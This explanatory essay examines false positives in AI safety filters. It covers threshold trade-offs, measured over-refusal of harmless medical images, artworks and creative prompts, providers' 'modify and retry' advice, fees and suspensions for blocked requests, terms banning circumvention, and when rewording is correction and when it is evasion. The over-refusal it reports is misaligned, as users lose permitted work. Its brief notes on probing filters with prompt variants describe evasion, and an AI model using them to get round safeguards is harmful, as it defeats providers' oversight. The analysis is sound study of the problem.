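# Fixing false positives in safety filters without teaching evasion

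## What is a false positive in a safety filter, and why are there so many?

Companies that offer AI models to the public run safety filters, which are automated checks that block, reroute or flag an input or output that appears to break the provider's rules. The rules cover subjects such as sexual images, graphic violence and help with weapons. The filters also stop a lot of material that the rules allow. In May 2025, urology researchers uploaded an ultrasound picture of a normal bladder to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to describe the findings. Copilot returned a content-policy message, although the picture was publicly available and contained nothing that could identify a patient. Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study*, report that Copilot refused 4 of their 16 medical images, while ChatGPT and Grok described all 16 and Gemini refused all 16.

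A false positive, or erroneous block, is allowed content that a filter wrongly blocks, so whether a block counts as one depends on what the provider allows. Copilot's refusals look like errors, because it described an ultrasound of fluid around a testicle but refused one of a bladder, and it is hard to think of a rule that would allow the first and forbid the second. Gemini's blanket refusal is harder to classify, because it would be correct under a rule against reading any medical images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, uses seven policies, including a strict family policy, one suited to lingerie advertising, and others suited to medical reference works and museum archives. The policy determines whether swimwear is a reason to block an image and whether artistic context can exempt it.

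### Where the filters sit

An image generator can check a request at several points. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (a system card is a developer's account of a model's risks and safeguards) describes text classifiers that screen the prompt before generation, image classifiers that screen uploaded pictures, and a final check on the finished image before the user sees it. The September 2026 successor builds on the same safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

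The model can also decline a request without a separate filter, because it was trained to. Google Cloud's documentation distinguishes these cases. A model refusal usually arrives as an ordinary text reply, while a filter block returns a reason code, with different codes for prompts and outputs. Some codes have little to do with harm. For example, one means that the output contains a face when the request's settings do not allow faces. A person waiting for a picture may not notice any of these differences.

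Most such checks are safety classifiers, which are trained models that score content as allowed or prohibited. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), from Google's ShieldGemma Team, describes a typical one, which receives an image, a written policy and the question of whether the image violates the policy. Apart from two tuning constants, the score is the likelihood of the answer "Yes" divided by the combined likelihood of "Yes" and "No". Whoever deploys the classifier picks the threshold score above which the filter blocks content.

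To match a picture against a list of known images, the provider computes a fingerprint of it, called a hash, and looks for that hash among those of pictures people have already identified as prohibited, chiefly child sexual abuse material. Matching cannot detect new prohibited images. It rarely flags an innocent picture, because that requires either two different pictures with matching hashes or a harmless picture added to the list by mistake. A classifier has to classify pictures that nobody has seen before. The errors discussed from here on come from classifiers and model refusals.

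### Two errors and one threshold

The opposite error is a false negative, or miss, in which the filter lets prohibited content through. Lowering the threshold catches more prohibited content but also more allowed content, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the scores of allowed and prohibited images overlap. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection for training image generators, shows how two nudity detectors score the collection. The images change gradually from safe to explicit as the score rises, and one band of scores contains mainly mild or harmless images, typically sculptures and paintings.

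The number of errors also depends on how rare prohibited content is. In a hypothetical example, a filter checks 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 are prohibited. It catches 95% of the prohibited images and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,000. That makes 950 correct blocks and 9,990 wrong ones, so about 91% of the 10,940 blocks are errors. The table adds two other hypothetical settings of the same filter.

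| Threshold | Prohibited images caught | Prohibited images missed | Allowed images blocked | Share of blocks that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 999 | 56% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 3%) | 990 | 10 | 29,970 | 97% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one blocks 40 more prohibited images and 19,980 more innocent ones, or roughly 500 innocent images for each prohibited one. The 91% is the share of blocked images that are innocent; an innocent image still has only a 1% chance of being blocked.

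Published accuracy figures tend to hide this, because test sets contain far more prohibited material than real traffic does. On Google's own test of about 500 images for the violence policy, 32% of them violating, ShieldGemma 2 caught 90.4% of the violating images, and 80.3% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 10% of the harmless images. At the same rates, if one image in a thousand were prohibited, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The true figure would be higher, because real traffic is easier than a test set built to be difficult, but it is unlikely to come near 80%. OpenAI's small general-purpose model GPT-4o mini did worse on the same images. It caught every violent image, but about 60% of its flags were wrong.

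Stacking filters works much like lowering a threshold, since each layer adds its own errors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get prohibited images. With filters on prompts and outputs only, the system avoided a violation in 95.5% of cases and a wrongful refusal in 94.1%. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first figure by 1.6 percentage points, to 97.1%, but lowered the second by 8.5 points, to 85.6%.

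### How often it happens

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and they measure it with prompts that sound risky and are not. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, had a language model write 4,600 such prompts for image generators in nine categories, from privacy to violence, and checked samples by hand. They ran up to 1,800 of them through five systems. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused 2.0% on average, DALL-E 3 through its programming interface (API) 18.5%, Imagen 3 29.1%, FLUX1.1-Pro 35.9%, and DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT 51.7%. That DALL-E 3 appears twice with such different results suggests stricter settings for the general public. (By August 2026 a developer was complaining of the reverse on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *API Issue*: the API blocked what ChatGPT accepted.)

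Stable Diffusion also tolerated harmful prompts. It gave a safe response to only 19.5% of a matching harmful set, against 82.5% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, and call the trade-off fundamental. In their table, however, DALL-E 3 through the API refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX and was also somewhat safer on the harmful ones, so a better filter can reduce both errors at once. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of their harmful counterparts, so its false positives there did not make it safer.

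None of these percentages describes ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts by keeping only those that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. Block rates also depend heavily on the material in image editing. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 330 safe pictures with themes close to a prohibited category and asked for neutral edits, such as a crop or a change of brightness. Google's Gemini image model blocked 10.6% of these requests and OpenAI's GPT image model 6.8%. With requests to obscure sensitive details included, the rates were about 11% and 7%. When given the same instructions for 200 everyday photographs, the models blocked 3.6% and 0.7%. Google's model was thus about three times as likely to block edits to harmless pictures with sensitive themes as edits to everyday photographs, and OpenAI's about ten times. Both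 models also blocked about a fifth of requests to obscure or soften something in an unsafe picture, although these edits would have made it safer.

*PGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for models that handle text and images, reports the best figures for real traffic. The filter's variants blocked 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries and 0.11% to 0.60% of harmless queries that combined text with other media. On two over-refusal benchmarks, they blocked 6% to 15% of queries. The 1% in the invented example is therefore a plausible order of magnitude.

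Providers' failure rates differ widely even on identical requests. To study stereotypes, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent the 1,831 everyday scene descriptions in *IMPLICIT-Bench* to several image generators, three times each. GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for 0.3% of requests, and Google's Nano Banana 2 failed for 21.2%. Most of the missing images were for prompts about race, religion and profession, but such prompts make up about two thirds of the benchmark.

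Models that read images seldom refuse harmless requests, but they refuse more often when the image contains writing. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) showed 18 models pictures of short written instructions with the request "Describe the image." When the instructions were harmless, 17 of the 18 models refused less than 2% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7%. When the instructions described something harmful, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. Ren and colleagues count these as over-refusals because describing a picture is a legitimate task. That is debatable, since a full description repeats the harmful text. They would prefer a description with a warning, which the best model gave in 12.9% of cases. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) provides clearer evidence because its queries were safe. Most models refused under 5%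 of them as plain text, but between 10% and 60% when the accompanying image contained rendered text.

### Who bears the errors

False positives mostly affect people whose legitimate work looks like something prohibited, and artists are the best-documented case. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three openly available nudity classifiers on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed. The classifiers flagged 7.4% to 35.8% of the WikiArt nudes as unsafe, and 21.5% to 47.9% of the contemporary works. The most lenient classifier was no better than the others at telling art from pornography. It passed more of both, including 28% of the pornographic images in a third set.

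Two of the three classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones, at 8.3% against 5.5% and 7.7% against 4.5%. The third showed almost no difference. Of the 81 WikiArt works that all three flagged, 93% show a woman, partly because the collection holds four times as many female nudes as male. Other studies also suggest that filters treat content about women more strictly, but their evidence is less precise. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), an audit of image generators, found blocks on women's health topics such as menstruation and childbirth, and warns that they could reinforce taboos. In the same audit, prompts for artistic nudes were blocked immediately if they contained the word "nude", while similar prompts without it were more likely to get through, which suggests that the filters reacted more to the keyword than to the meaning.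 *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) reports stricter moderation of content about women and attributes it partly to providers' fear of scandal over deepfake pornography. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also warns that nudity detectors flag more images of women, but relies on an investigation from 2023. The size of the gap in the filters that providers run today is unknown.

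The evidence on swimwear is even thinner. Riccio and colleagues note that early detectors, which measured the share of skin-coloured pixels, misjudged people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies. Current classifiers do not count pixels in that way.

Image generators can refuse requests for pictures of people even when no nudity is involved. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of cultural subjects, got images from DALL-E 3 for only 33.5% of its requests in the category "people" and 78.5% in "art", against roughly 95% to 98% for food, fashion, architecture and celebrations. Yudovich and colleagues met refusals in medicine, and image generators refuse some medical requests too. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* (2026) reports that Claude and Copilot declined to produce pictures of skin cancers, citing the risk that patients would diagnose themselves,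 while ChatGPT and Gemini produced them. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tested models on interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused a map for an escape from a mental hospital, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 classed four harmless creative prompts as cyber misuse and did so again on several further attempts.

Researchers who study disturbing material lose data when safety filters block it. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which used standard picture sets from psychology, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both blocked nudity, and Gemini also blocked severe injuries. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini refused about 1.1% of inputs overall and about 4.8% for nudity and body exposure, so the audit undercounted some of the content it was looking for. Many of these blocks are errors only if the provider's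 rules make an exception for research.

### Wide margins on purpose

Providers foresee and accept some erroneous blocks because blocking can do less expected damage than letting content through. Suppose a miss does damage *M*, an erroneous block does damage *E*, and the content is prohibited with probability *p*. Blocking does less expected damage whenever *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *E*, that is, whenever *p* is above *E* / (*E* + *M*). If a miss is a thousand times as bad as an erroneous block, the filter should stop anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being prohibited. On those assumptions, this threshold is right even though nearly everyone the filter stops will be innocent.

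Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, though it has since narrowed the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that people with such aims know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Legitimate and dangerous work also overlap. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic expected many false positives but judged that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. It also considered the alternative, which was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. To reduce the harm from each false positive, it sent blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

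The argument depends on *M* being enormous. OpenAI applies a similar rule to everyday text moderation, where the stakes are usually much lower. Its help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* says it is "better to catch too much than miss a genuinely unsafe response". Missing a painted nude or a holiday photograph may embarrass the provider but do little other harm. Because the provider sets the threshold while the user bears the harm of an erroneous block, the provider can easily set *E* too low.

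## What do providers tell people whose legitimate content is blocked?

Providers usually tell people to change the input and try again. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, puts that instruction in the error message itself. Its undated reference page, *Content filtering overview*, also ends the entry for a blocked prompt with "Modify the prompt and try again."

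Neither text explains what to modify, and sometimes users can change very little. In June 2026, a developer posting as dw-eastwind (2026) described in *Azure OpenAI API* a system that prepares price quotes for industrial safety equipment. A customer asked for a detection tube, a standard product that measures gas in workplaces, and Azure blocked the request. The error showed one category, related to physical harm, at medium severity. The developer guessed that a chemical term in the product's name had triggered the filter. A customer who needs that tube can do little to reword the request, since it consists mostly of the product's name.

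### Advice about text

The most specific advice is in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, an undated page about a model from 2025. The page covers filters that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lists harmless inputs that can trigger them. These include encoded data, such as the strings of characters that programmers use to label versions of their code, and very long instructions with intricate conditions. Both resemble the ways people try to hide a prohibited request. Anthropic therefore suggests explaining what encoded data is for, keeping instructions simple, and leaving biology out of any request that does not need it. It also suggests rephrasing the question, describing its legitimate purpose, switching to the older Sonnet 4 and sending feedback.

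The version for developers, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, adds that their software can automatically resend a blocked request to Sonnet 4 and keep a log that would show patterns in the errors.

This is good advice for a programmer whose code label has triggered a weapons filter, since explaining or deleting the label takes almost no effort. But a microbiologist cannot leave out the biology, and Anthropic mentions an access scheme for vetted users in that position.

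Anthropic's advice for its newer Fable models is shorter. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which is undated but cites measurements from September 2026, says that after a block, a conversation in Anthropic's apps normally moves to a less capable Opus model and stays there. The user can switch back, but the blocked request stays in the conversation and may trigger the filter again. Anthropic therefore tells users that "editing your previous message before retrying often helps."

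The filter checks everything the model reads, so editing a message helps partly by removing the flagged text from the conversation. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* page tells developers that refusals will continue until they remove or rephrase the refused message or clear the conversation history. The Fable filters also check memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so someone whose uploaded document caused the block could rewrite their own message many times without effect.

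For these models, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instead recommends that developers first resend the request unchanged to another Claude model. The exception is a request for the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends no other model for this and tells developers to ask for something else, such as a short explanation of the answer or the evidence behind it. If a reworded request still fails, it tells them to contact support and quote the request's ID.

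Google gives detailed rewording advice for only one kind of block. Its undated *Troubleshooting guide* for developers who use its Gemini models covers "recitation", in which the model stops because its output may resemble certain existing data. Google suggests making the prompt "as unique as possible" and raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. Both changes push the model towards a different output, which helps someone who wanted original text and triggered the filter by accident, but not someone who wanted the existing passage. For a safety block, Google only tells developers to review the prompt against the filter settings they chose.

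OpenAI differs from the other providers. Its *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* tells people to read the usage policies, or to contact support if they think the block was a mistake, and does not suggest rewording. In its Playground, a page for trying out models, OpenAI asks users to click a thumbs-down icon next to the warning. Its image error message gives a request number and directs people to the help centre, but a user in *Just trying to help report errors* could not find a form there for submitting the number.

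### Advice about images

Image services mostly offer the same remedies, though users can also swap one picture for another. Adobe tells users of its Firefly image generator to reword a rejected prompt to fit its guidelines and try again (page last updated 1 April 2026). In *Why Your AI Content Request Was Blocked*, a help page for the video service AI Studios, Rida S. likewise asks people to read the guidelines before adjusting the request.

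Runway's *Why am I receiving errors when trying to generate?* is more useful, because the video company's error message identifies which input broke the rules and in which category, so the user can change the prompt or replace the offending image or video. Anyone who suspects a false positive can send feedback, but this will not unblock the original input, and support staff cannot override the block. A companion page, Runway's *How can I provide feedback*, tells users to click the feedback button, confirm, then modify the inputs and try again.

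Higgsfield's *Why was my content flagged as NSFW* lists swimwear, athletic content and medical imagery among the safe material that its filters commonly flag. Higgsfield offers image and video models from several other companies, which run their own filters, so it often cannot see why a request failed. It advises users to replace ambiguous words with neutral, specific ones, use a reference image with a clearer composition, add a written description to an image submitted without one, or try a different model. Like Runway, it cannot reverse a block.

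Other companies rely less on asking users to edit their content. Kaiber's *Why Was My Generation Blocked Due to Content Moderation?* lists common triggers, including nudity, national flags and unreadable writing, and refers confused users to support. *Why was my image or text rejected by moderation*, from the portrait-animation company D-ID, recommends rephrasing only for text. For a blocked picture of a recognisable person, D-ID offers some paying customers a manual review or an override.

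None of these companies advises people to alter a blocked picture's file without changing what the picture shows. Higgsfield uses the word "adjust" in a heading about the reference image, but in the explanation below it asks for a different picture. Runway comes closest, suggesting that users reduce the resolution of reference media. It gives this tip for failures in other companies' models, and it receives little information about those failures. Elsewhere, Runway lists images with too high or too low a resolution among the causes of ordinary technical errors. A failure in another company's model can also be a rejected input, so someone whose picture was blocked might follow the tip, but Runway does not offer it as a way to get a picture past a filter.

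The table sorts the official advice by what it asks of the user. Entries without a date come from undated pages.

| What the user should do | Who advises it |
|---|---|
| Change the input, with no indication of how | Microsoft; Runway; Anthropic on Fable, about September 2026 |
| Remove or replace the sensitive element | Anthropic on Sonnet 4.5, for unneeded biology; Runway; Higgsfield; D-ID, for text |
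| Add context | Anthropic on Sonnet 4.5, for encoded data and the purpose of a request; Higgsfield, for images sent without text |
| Change the form | Adobe, April 2026; Anthropic on Sonnet 4.5, for complicated instructions; Google, for recitation only |
| Use another model | Anthropic, about September 2026; Higgsfield |
| Report the error | OpenAI; Runway; Anthropic; Kaiber |

The first row is the troublesome one because "modify the prompt" could mean either removing the part that the rules forbid or asking for the same thing in words that the filter does not recognise. Someone whose request was harmless loses nothing by rewording it, but someone whose request was rightly blocked can take the same advice. Some companies all but recommend rewording. The video company invideo tells readers in *Why does my AI image request get blocked or refused?*, updated on 1 August 2026, that they can usually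 "route around" false refusals by rephrasing.

In a separate guide to false positives in its moderation service, Microsoft tells customers to confirm the error, adjust their filter settings and report any errors that remain. None of these steps changes the content, so a provider can help customers without advising them to alter it.

### What people hear on support forums

Replies on company forums go further than the official pages. Staff wrote some of them, but they answer individual questions and do not set policy.

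Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reported that a model on Azure refused a harmless one-word prompt even with the content filters off, but accepted it after a slight change. A moderator on Microsoft's forum, labeled there as external staff, replied in August 2025 that the refusal probably came from the model's own safety mechanisms. The moderator first suggested modifying the prompt slightly, since small changes "can bypass the issue", and also suggested writing longer prompts with more context and reporting words that failed consistently.

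*Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes a harder case from May 2026, involving a voice assistant that answers questions about vaccination from public-health sources. Azure accepted general questions about vaccine safety but blocked questions about whether a well-known false claim about vaccines was true, which is when a correct answer matters most.

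An external staff moderator recommended simplifying and rephrasing the prompt, adding context, removing sensitive words from the source data, and checking the filter settings. The moderator also suggested sending small test prompts to find out which part caused the block. This is a sensible way to debug software, but attackers do the same on a larger scale, submitting variants to learn what a filter blocks. The reply may not have been checked much, since it cites Anthropic's support site to explain how Microsoft's filter works. A volunteer moderator proposed that the assistant reword each question in more neutral language before sending it to the model. The volunteer at least recognised that Rota cannot ask members of the public to phrase their worries differently.

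Adobe's forum contains the nearest thing to staff advice about changing a picture's appearance. In July 2025, White (2025) complained in *images not meeting guidelines* that Firefly had rejected a plain silhouette of a human figure, used only to set up a composition. White made about five versions before Firefly accepted one with a changed background. An Adobe community manager explained that even small changes like this can affect the outcome, but did not recommend them as a fix. Instead, Adobe's staff asked for the image, passed it to the product team and reported back that Firefly had flagged it as possible nudity, which White had not learned from the earlier attempts.

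In *Image generation keeps failing with 'Content blocked'*, a post on Google's developer forum, Terry_Mingle asked why modest pictures of a fashion model kept failing. A reply from someone whose connection to Google is unclear suggested using stylised or illustrated images instead of photographs of real people. That means submitting a different picture, which may be no use to a fashion photographer.

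### What a second attempt can cost

Following the advice is not free of risk, because some providers count blocked requests and some charge for them.

Runway does both. It warns users of its app that repeatedly submitting the same blocked content may lead to suspension, so it insists that they change the input. Its rule for developers is broader. According to Runway's *Content Moderation System*, an account that makes too many moderated requests will be suspended, whether or not the requests are identical. So a user who edits after every block, as Runway's help page recommends, can still add to the count with each failed edit. On a service with such a rule, White's harmless silhouette would have added about four blocked requests. Runway does not state the limit or whether mistaken blocks count toward it, but developers can appeal a suspension.

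Runway advises developers to run their own moderation check before calling its service. The extra check protects their account but adds false positives. Runway charges as many credits for a blocked request as for a successful one, but Higgsfield automatically returns the credits for almost all models.

Anthropic began charging for some refusals in 2026. Under the version of its *Refusals and fallback* in force that June, a refusal before any output was free and did not count against rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send. The current version counts every refusal against those limits and bills refusals before any output in three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Refusals for cybersecurity and general harms remain free unless the model has already started to answer.

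The stated purpose of charging for refused requests is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. When refusals were free, a customer could test the filter's limits without paying. With a charge per request, someone who submits ten thousand variants pays ten thousand times as much as someone who hits the filter once. As of September 2026, Anthropic also tries to spare honest users by billing only where it measures the fewest false positives.

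How well that protects them depends on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. Anthropic made the Fable filters broad on purpose and does not recommend the models for professional biology research. If a toxicologist asks a legitimate question in an area that Anthropic means to block, the block may not appear in its error figures. The toxicologist still pays for both the refusal and the fallback model's answer.

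SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, charges $0.05 for a request to its Responses API, one of its interfaces for developers, if its system flags the request before generation as breaking the usage guidelines, according to the company's *Pricing*. In other cases, the customer pays for the generation as usual. At the listed rates for Grok 4.7, a question of 500 tokens (pieces of words) and an answer of 1,000 tokens would cost $0.007, before any charge for reasoning, so a blocked question can cost about seven times as much as an answered one. The price list includes no exception for requests blocked by mistake.

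These sums are trivial for an individual but matter more to a business that sends many legitimate requests on a sensitive subject. If a medical publisher sends 100,000 allowed requests a month through SpaceXAI's interface and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them before generation, the publisher pays $50 in penalties. If it follows the common advice to reword and retry, each failed retry costs another five cents. Suspension is the larger worry for such a business, because a provider that counts blocked requests would see 1,000 in a month from a customer that had broken no rule.

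### Whether rewording could break the terms of use

Providers that tell people to modify and retry also forbid them from getting around safety filters. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) ban this for individuals, and its *Services Agreement* repeats the ban for business customers. Its *Usage policies* (2026) add a shorter version for everyone. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain one ban, and its *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, contains a fuller one. Microsoft has separate rules for consumers and for business customers, with the business rules in the acceptable use policy of its product terms.

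| Document | In force from | What it forbids | Does the ban mention intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, terms of use | January 2026 | Bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No |
| OpenAI, usage policies | November 2026 | "Circumventing our safeguards" | No |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | October 2025 | Bypassing "any of our systems or protective measures" | No |
| Anthropic, usage policy | November 2026 | Intentionally bypassing guardrails without authorisation, for example by jailbreaking | Yes |
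| Microsoft, business terms | Undated | Intentionally evading restrictions in "metaprompts", the standing instructions given to a model | Yes |
| Microsoft, consumer policy | Undated | Circumventing access to or use of a service, for example by trying to "jailbreak" an AI system | No |

None of these clauses defines circumvention. Anthropic and Microsoft give the example of jailbreaking, which means manipulating a model into producing what its rules forbid. Microsoft's business clause is narrower than the others because it concerns a model's instructions and does not mention content filters. Another Microsoft clause may also apply. SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, reports that on 15 June 2026 Microsoft added a ban on attempts to circumvent the limits it sets on its programming interfaces. Those limits might include content filters, although the clause could equally be about volume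 of use.

Read literally, the OpenAI clauses and Anthropic's consumer terms could apply to someone who rewords a harmless prompt until it passes, because that person has bypassed a protective measure. The bans contain no exception for content blocked by mistake.

That reading is probably wrong, at least where the provider recommended the change. A company that tells customers to edit a message and try again can hardly treat the edit as a breach. The contracts lend this some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to follow their published guidelines as well as their terms, and advice on a help page is arguably such a guideline. Anthropic also states in its usage policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Higgsfield distinguishes rephrasing from evasion most clearly. Its support staff will help customers rephrase a prompt to reduce false positives, but its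 terms prohibit bypassing moderation.

The argument is weaker the further the source of the advice is from the provider. OpenAI's page on blocked prompts does not recommend rewording, so a ChatGPT user who rewords a prompt is relying on common sense, not on an invitation. An invideo article about routing around refusals cannot give permission on behalf of the company that runs the filter. A forum reply from a staff moderator falls somewhere in between. Yoshioka might cite such a reply in a dispute, although its use of the word "bypass" would not help.

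*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025, with academic researchers in mind, and found substantial variation in strictness. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so a scholar who submits variants of a blocked picture to document an error might break the rules even if every variant is innocent.

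In practice, an honest user is more likely to be harmed by a provider's suspicion than by the wording of its contract. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle or suspend users it suspects of a violation. OpenAI warns that it may block prompts that appear to be attempts to circumvent its content policies. Microsoft filters individual requests on Azure and also monitors for behaviour that suggests misuse. Someone probing a filter would probably send a run of similar prompts, each slightly different from the last, but so would a patient user following the instruction to modify and retry. To tell them apart, the provider has to look at what changed between versions and whether the content was allowed in the first place.

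## When is changing an input a correction, and when is it evasion?

Let *x* be an input that a filter has blocked, and *x′* the changed version that the user submits next. The filter's verdict, *f*, is either "blocked" or "allowed", and the user gets through when *f*(*x′*) is "allowed". The content also has a true status, *y*, which is "allowed" or "prohibited" under the provider's rules. Whether the change was a correction or evasion depends on *y*.

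| Status of the original | Status of the new version | What the user has done |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | Corrected an erroneous block |
| Prohibited | Prohibited | Evaded the filter |
| Prohibited | Allowed | Removed what broke the rules |
| Allowed | Prohibited | Added something prohibited that the filter misses |

A correction is hard to tell from an evasion when the edit leaves the input's status unchanged. Adobe's filter flagged White's silhouette as nudity, then passed it after a change of background. The same change might get a prohibited picture past the filter. The edit and the new verdict are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing *y*, which the provider cannot observe directly and needs the filter to estimate.

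Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, draw similar distinctions for automated decisions such as hiring. An applicant who lies about work experience is gaming the system, while one who takes a course in the software that the job requires has really improved. An applicant who deletes signs of gender from a résumé, because the screening software wrongly counts them against her, is correcting an error. Cofone and Strandburg regard both the course and the deletion as good for society. (They name errors from the applicant's side, so their "false negative", a deserving applicant whom the software rejects, corresponds to a false positive in a safety filter.)

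### One calculation with two names

Machine-learning researchers have met the same ambiguity. A counterfactual explanation tells someone the smallest change to their input that would have changed an automated decision, for example that a bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Both can come from the same calculation, which searches for the *x′* that minimises

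*d*(*x*, *x′*) + *λ* · *d′*(*f*(*x′*), desired verdict)

Here *d* measures the size of the change, *d′* measures how far the new verdict is from the desired one, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The formula does not include the true status *y*.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, go further and call the two formally equivalent. They say the difference is in meaning, because a person can understand and act on a salary but not the brightness of one pixel.

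Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two differ by definition, mainly because the classifier must get an adversarial example wrong. If a classifier is always right, one can still find the nearest input that would receive a different verdict, so counterfactual explanations exist, but nobody can fool the classifier, so adversarial examples do not. This distinction meets Freiesleben's aim of a definition that does not depend on anyone's intentions.

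White's edited silhouette is not adversarial by that definition, no matter how arbitrary the edit was, because the rules allowed the picture and the filter ended up classifying it correctly. But the definition only covers inputs that have a true label. Freiesleben notes that even experts may disagree about the right label, and content rules produce many such cases.

### Advice that assumes the refusal was right

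*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within their control, such as income but not age. Its method finds the smallest such changes and lists them for the applicant. Because the method looks only for changes that flip the decision, it can suggest odd ones. For example, the list for one 28-year-old loan applicant includes having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

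Ustun and colleagues recognise that if a bank rightly expects someone to default, telling them how to get the loan anyway could harm them, unless the same step also makes them better able to repay. They suggest listing only steps that would probably change whether the person repays, as well as the bank's decision. But they only work through the case where the bank was right to refuse.

*RECAST* (2021) applies recourse to content filtering. It describes a tool that shows people which parts of their text raise a toxicity classifier's score, so they can edit the text until the score falls. Because the tool uses the classifier itself to measure toxicity, people can lower the score either by being more polite or by rewording an insult so that it is just as insulting but the classifier fails to recognise it.

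*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which means changing the verdict, from improvement, which means changing the underlying fact. In its example, a hospital uses software to predict which visitors have Covid. Cough drops suppress a symptom and so may change the prediction, but they do not make anyone less infectious. Vaccination lowers the risk itself. Promising a favourable prediction to visitors who take cough drops would be, in the paper's words, "a binding commitment to misclassification". The ICR method therefore considers only actions that affect the outcome, and picks the one that requires the least effort while making the good outcome sufficiently probable. Any accurate classifier will give a favourable prediction to people who follow this advice, even after the classifier is updated.

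"Improve, don't game" is the right advice for someone whose picture breaks the rules, but someone who is wrongly flagged has nothing to improve. A hospital visitor who coughs because of hay fever has no infection, yet software that detects only the cough might send her to be vaccinated. Cough drops would produce the correct verdict at once, so a promise to accept the result after she takes them would be a commitment to classify her correctly. Telling a retailer with permissible swimwear photographs to dress the models in more clothes is like sending her to be vaccinated. The new pictures would pass, but the retailer would have had to replace acceptable photographs because of the filter's mistake.

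König and colleagues do not claim to cover this case. They treat contesting a decision as a separate goal from recourse, and add in a footnote that gaming may be justified when a predictor does something morally questionable. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) address the neglected goal, contestability, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Contestability starts from the possibility that the decision was wrong, whereas recourse assumes it was right.

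They also distinguish two ways a decision can be correct. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the true status. It is epistemically correct if it follows from applying the decision maker's chosen threshold to the true probability, given the facts they have. If a filter blocks anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and a harmless biology question looks 2% likely to be dangerous based on its wording, blocking it is epistemically correct but normatively wrong. The biologist who asked can't complain that the filter malfunctioned, but she can offer evidence beyond the question's wording.

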